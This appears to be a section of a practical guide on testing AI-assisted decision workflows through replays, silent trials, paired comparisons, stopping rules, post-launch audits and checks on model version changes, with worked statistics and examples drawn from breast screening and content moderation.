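In a replay, the team applies the proposed threshold and routing to recent cases that the AI didn't train on. If the design has a person see the AI's answer, the team has to guess what that person would have done. These guesses can be badly wrong because people may overrule the AI, as the arbiters in Warren and colleagues' study did for many of the cancers the AI had flagged.

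Past cases also have reliable labels only where someone looked closely, which causes verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan and biopsies are done mostly on those with abnormal scans. The last column extends the biopsy results to everyone with the same scan result.

| Scan | People | Biopsies | Cancers found | Cancers if everyone had a biopsy |
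| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | About 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | About 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 50 of 55, or 91%. Using the estimates in the last column lowers it to 67 of 117, or 57%. The same correction raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

The correction is unreliable because it depends on only five cancers. The 95% confidence interval for the cancer rate among people with normal scans runs from about 4% to 27%, so sensitivity could be from 38% to 80%. People who have a biopsy despite a normal scan probably have some other reason for concern, so they aren't typical of everyone with a normal scan.

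On a platform, most labels come from posts that users reported or the old AI flagged. Suppose a new AI recognizes threats in slang that nobody reported. If the team treats unreviewed posts as harmless, it will count these correct detections as false alarms. The team can avoid this by having experts label a random sample of the unreviewed posts, plus posts on which the old and new systems disagree. In the GEMINI screening study, people found 11 more cancers only because they reviewed scans that the AI alone had flagged.

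### Running the AI silently

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On past images, it had a 90% chance of scoring a random kidney that needed surgery above one that didn't. That chance fell to 50%, the same as guessing, when the AI was tested on new patients with its answers hidden from the doctors, and it flagged every kidney.

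The researchers first suspected that the new patients' younger age was the cause, but adjusting for age barely helped. The main cause was the image format. The AI had learned from JPEG files, and the new images were PNGs. Saving them as JPEGs raised the figure to about 85%, and a retrained version reached about 91% in a second silent trial. The fault hadn't affected any child's treatment.

Live systems also lose cases. De Vries and colleagues report that during GEMINI, images from 4,992 women, or 29% of those eligible, never reached the AI because old software ended the session after 30 minutes of inactivity. A replay can't reveal this kind of fault because it uses images already collected.

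Silent running also tests the threshold at which the AI calls a patient back. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* set thresholds using scans from around 2016 and ran the AI silently at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24. In the first two weeks, the AI would have called back 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Raising the thresholds lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%. The goal was to keep the AI within two percentage points of the first reader, so the second service was still well over the limit.

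Two weeks were enough to notice too many callbacks, but missed cancers take much longer to measure. The whole silent run of about two months included only 73 cancers found at screening. Someone also has to check the AI's hidden answers. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such tests and no formal guidelines for them. Most of the tests reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the AI's answers against the clinical truth at the site.

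### Comparing the workflow with people alone and AI alone

A workflow that combines people and AI has to beat both people alone and the AI alone, or the organization could get better results by removing one of them. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) summarizes Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's analysis of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In one case, people were right 55% of the time, people with AI 69%, and the AI alone 73%. Testing the combination only against people would show a 14-point gain, but not that the AI alone was another four points more accurate.

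A running workflow doesn't show what the people or the AI would have done alone. Reviewers who have seen the AI's answer can't reliably say what they would have decided without it. If the AI answers before anyone intervenes, a log can preserve its unassisted answer. But if an engineer redirects a coding agent halfway through a task, nobody knows how the agent would have finished.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, propose repeating some tasks with a person alone and some with the AI alone. Since repeats are expensive, their method chooses which tasks to repeat:

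1. The team does a small pilot set of tasks in all three ways.
2. It uses the pilot to estimate how close each comparison is, and to build a model that predicts how a person alone or the AI alone would do on a given task.
3. Every later task gets two probabilities, one of a repeat by a person alone and one of a repeat by the AI alone. They are higher where the result is hard to predict or the comparison is close, and lower where a repeat costs more.
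4. Software draws tasks at random with these probabilities, and the team repeats them.
5. The team concludes that the workflow beats both alternatives only if the lower confidence limit of its gain is above zero in both comparisons.

Within each comparison, the probability is proportional to a square root, up to a minimum and a maximum:

chance of a repeat ∝ √(expected squared prediction error / cost of a repeat)

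A repeat that costs four times as much is therefore half as likely. The estimate for each task then corrects for the fact that most tasks have no repeat:

gain = workflow's result − predicted result − (actual result − predicted result) / chance of a repeat

The last term applies only to repeated tasks. Suppose the workflow gets a task right (1), the model predicts that a person alone would score 0.8, and there is a 20% chance that a person repeats the task. Without a repeat, the estimated gain is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If a person repeats the task and also gets it right, the estimate is 1 − 0.8 − (1 − 0.8)/0.2 = −0.8. Over many such tasks, the average is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, which is the true gain because the person does as well as the workflow. Bad predictions make the result noisier but don't bias it.

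Khosravi and Huo also reanalyzed 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and possible melanomas in six settings. In all six, doctors with AI gave more accurate probabilities than doctors alone but less accurate ones than the AI alone. On a coding benchmark, by contrast, people and AI together solved more of the tasks (31.11%) than people alone (18.89%) or the AI alone (0.67%).

Simulations tested the method in cases where the workflow did beat both alternatives. When one comparison was much harder to settle than the other, the method reached the right conclusion 77.1% of the time, compared with 65.1% for a standard method with the same budget. When the comparisons were equally hard, it was right 39.1% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the standard method. An organization that doesn't expect one comparison to be much harder to settle can use the standard method. With either method, the people who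 repeat tasks must not have seen the AI's answers.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose 2% of cases are positive, and an organization sends 10,000 cases through the old process and another 10,000 through the new one. Each group contains about 200 positives. If the old process catches 85% of them and the new one 90%, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 200) ≈ 0.033

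The difference of 0.05 is about 1.5 standard errors, and the usual test requires about two. A trial of this size would detect the improvement only about a third of the time.

A paired design, in which both processes judge the same cases, needs fewer of them. Suppose the new process catches 16 of 200 positives that the old one misses, and the old one catches 6 that the new one misses. The difference is again 10 positives, or five percentage points. But the other 178 positives, on which the processes agree, no longer add noise:

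(16 − 6) / √(16 + 6) ≈ 2.1 standard errors

The table gives the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Design | Cases | Judgments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate cases for each process | About 69,000 | About 69,000 |
| Same cases, independent errors | About 34,000 | About 69,000 |
| Same cases, overlapping errors as in the example | About 17,000 | About 34,000 |

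Running both processes on the same cases also saves expert time, because experts need to label only the cases where the two disagree to find out which catches more positives. They must also label a random sample of the remaining cases to estimate the sensitivity of either process.

Replay and silent running allow a case-by-case comparison of the old and new processes, since both judge the same cases. In a live trial, the organization can get the same comparison by having another reviewer judge each case the old way, without seeing the new result. An expert then settles any disagreement, which protects the people affected. But reviewers who know about this backup may be less careful.

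### The randomized share and its stopping rules

Software should choose the cases for the trial at random. In PRAIM, radiologists decided when to use the AI, so Eisemann and colleagues had to correct for their choices. If the same reviewers use both the old and new designs, they may carry habits from the new one into the old one. Assigning whole shifts or reviewers at random avoids this, but makes the comparison less precise because there are fewer shifts or reviewers than cases.

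On a platform with 10,000 reports a day, a 5% share contains 500 reports and about 10 violations, so collecting 200 violations takes about 20 days. Two hundred violations are too few to measure a small change in sensitivity, but the 9,800 harmless posts reported in that time are enough to detect a rise in the false alarm rate from 5% to 6%.

The team should agree on stopping rules before the trial, because people who have spent months on a project are good at explaining away bad results. The platform's rules might look like this:

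| What happens | What the team does |
| --- | --- |
| The new design misses a serious threat that the old process would probably have caught | Pauses the trial the same day |
| Wrongful removals are more than one percentage point above the old process | Returns to the old process and changes the threshold |
| Cases wait more than a day for a reviewer | Stops extending the trial until there are enough reviewers |
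| The trial reaches its planned size without any of these problems | Doubles the share |

Checking the results repeatedly during a trial increases the chance of a false conclusion. If a team tests the data ten times as it accumulates, at the usual 5% level, it has about a 19% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. The team can accept that risk when it would only pause the trial in response, but it should wait for the planned number of cases before concluding that the new design is better.

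### Audits after launch

After launch, people should check a random sample from every branch where software decides alone. On a social media platform, the branches might be posts the AI removes, posts it leaves up and reports it closes. Checking only what the AI discards would miss some of these branches. If the AI removes 100 of 10,000 posts, a random sample of 500 posts contains only about five removals, so the team has to sample each branch separately and weight each branch's results by its size.

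The organization should also keep a small random share of cases on the old process. Otherwise it will gradually lose its only direct evidence of how well people perform without the AI.

Reliable results for each language or patient group can take years to collect. The London researchers estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 cancers per group. At the rate cancers accumulated in their silent run, a group that made up 10% of the women would take more than three years to reach that number. An audit can combine several months of data or sample small groups more heavily. A few serious errors in one language justify an investigation before the statistics are conclusive.

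Drift is easier to notice in numbers that need no labels, such as the share of cases the AI flags. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* describes a Scottish program where a software update on the X-ray machines raised the AI's monthly callback rate from 8–13% to 24–39%. The AI hadn't changed, and the first human reader's rate stayed below 8%. Comparing the two rates helps rule out a real rise in cancer, which would affect both. The researchers set a separate AI threshold for each version of the X-ray software.

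An alarm could go off when the share of flagged cases leaves its normal range. With 10,000 cases a week and a usual share of 11.6%, chance alone would rarely move the share by more than one percentage point. Real streams vary more than that from week to week, as the London researchers found, so the range should be based on past weeks. Only the audit samples can detect errors that leave the share unchanged, such as when the AI flags more harmless posts and fewer violations.

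### When the model changes

Thresholds need to be checked again for each new model version, even if the vendor calls it an improvement. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of language models score research proposals. After the update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the model gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-ranked group changed. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so someone reading a few answers might not have noticed the problem.

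One suggestion is to run about 200 test calls before switching to a new version. If the new scores bunch together, the organization shouldn't use the new version. If the order of the cases has changed, the organization should score the cases again. If the scores have all moved up or down but the order is the same, recalibration is enough.

Averages can also hide new errors. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, yet on 8.3% of the questions the share of right answers fell by at least 20 points. The next version, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring but almost the same when small differences in format were allowed. Such differences matter if other software has to read the answer.

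*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no reliable general way to predict which answers will get worse when a model is updated, so an organization has to run the old and new versions on its own labelled cases. If another AI scores the answers, people should check a random sample of its scores and correct the comparison for its errors, as *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) recommends.

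The comparison should measure how well the AI does its job in the workflow. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a breast screening AI on 117,709 Norwegian exams. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%. Among cancers that appeared between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%. A screening program that uses the AI to catch cancers radiologists miss would have gained little from the upgrade.

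Vendors also retire models. In the open-source applications that *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined, four in five moves away from a retired model happened after it had been shut off. Whoever is responsible for the model should know its retirement date and start testing a replacement while the old version is still available, because they can't run both on the same new cases afterwards.

### Measures that mislead

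The share of cases that the AI handles alone is useful only alongside the error rate among those cases, because anyone who can change the threshold can raise the share in a minute. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* declined to average the workload savings from different studies for this reason, calling the saving "a configuration parameter".

Agreement between people and AI can look impressive when positives are rare. If a reviewer and an AI each flagged a random 2% of cases, they would still agree on 96%:

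0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 ≈ 0.96

High agreement with the AI can also mean that people follow it too readily, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out. Planted test cases can distinguish this overreliance from good judgment.

Average handling time depends on the mix of cases and often leaves out the work that mistakes cause later. Suppose a team spends 5 minutes on each of 100 cases, and 2 come back and take another 15 minutes each. With AI, the average falls to 4 minutes, but 10 cases come back:

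before: 100 × 5 + 2 × 15 = 530 minutes

after: 100 × 4 + 10 × 15 = 550 minutes

Handling time can fall by 20% while the team's total work increases. The team could detect this by dividing all human time, including arbitration, audits and repeat contacts, by the number of correctly settled cases.
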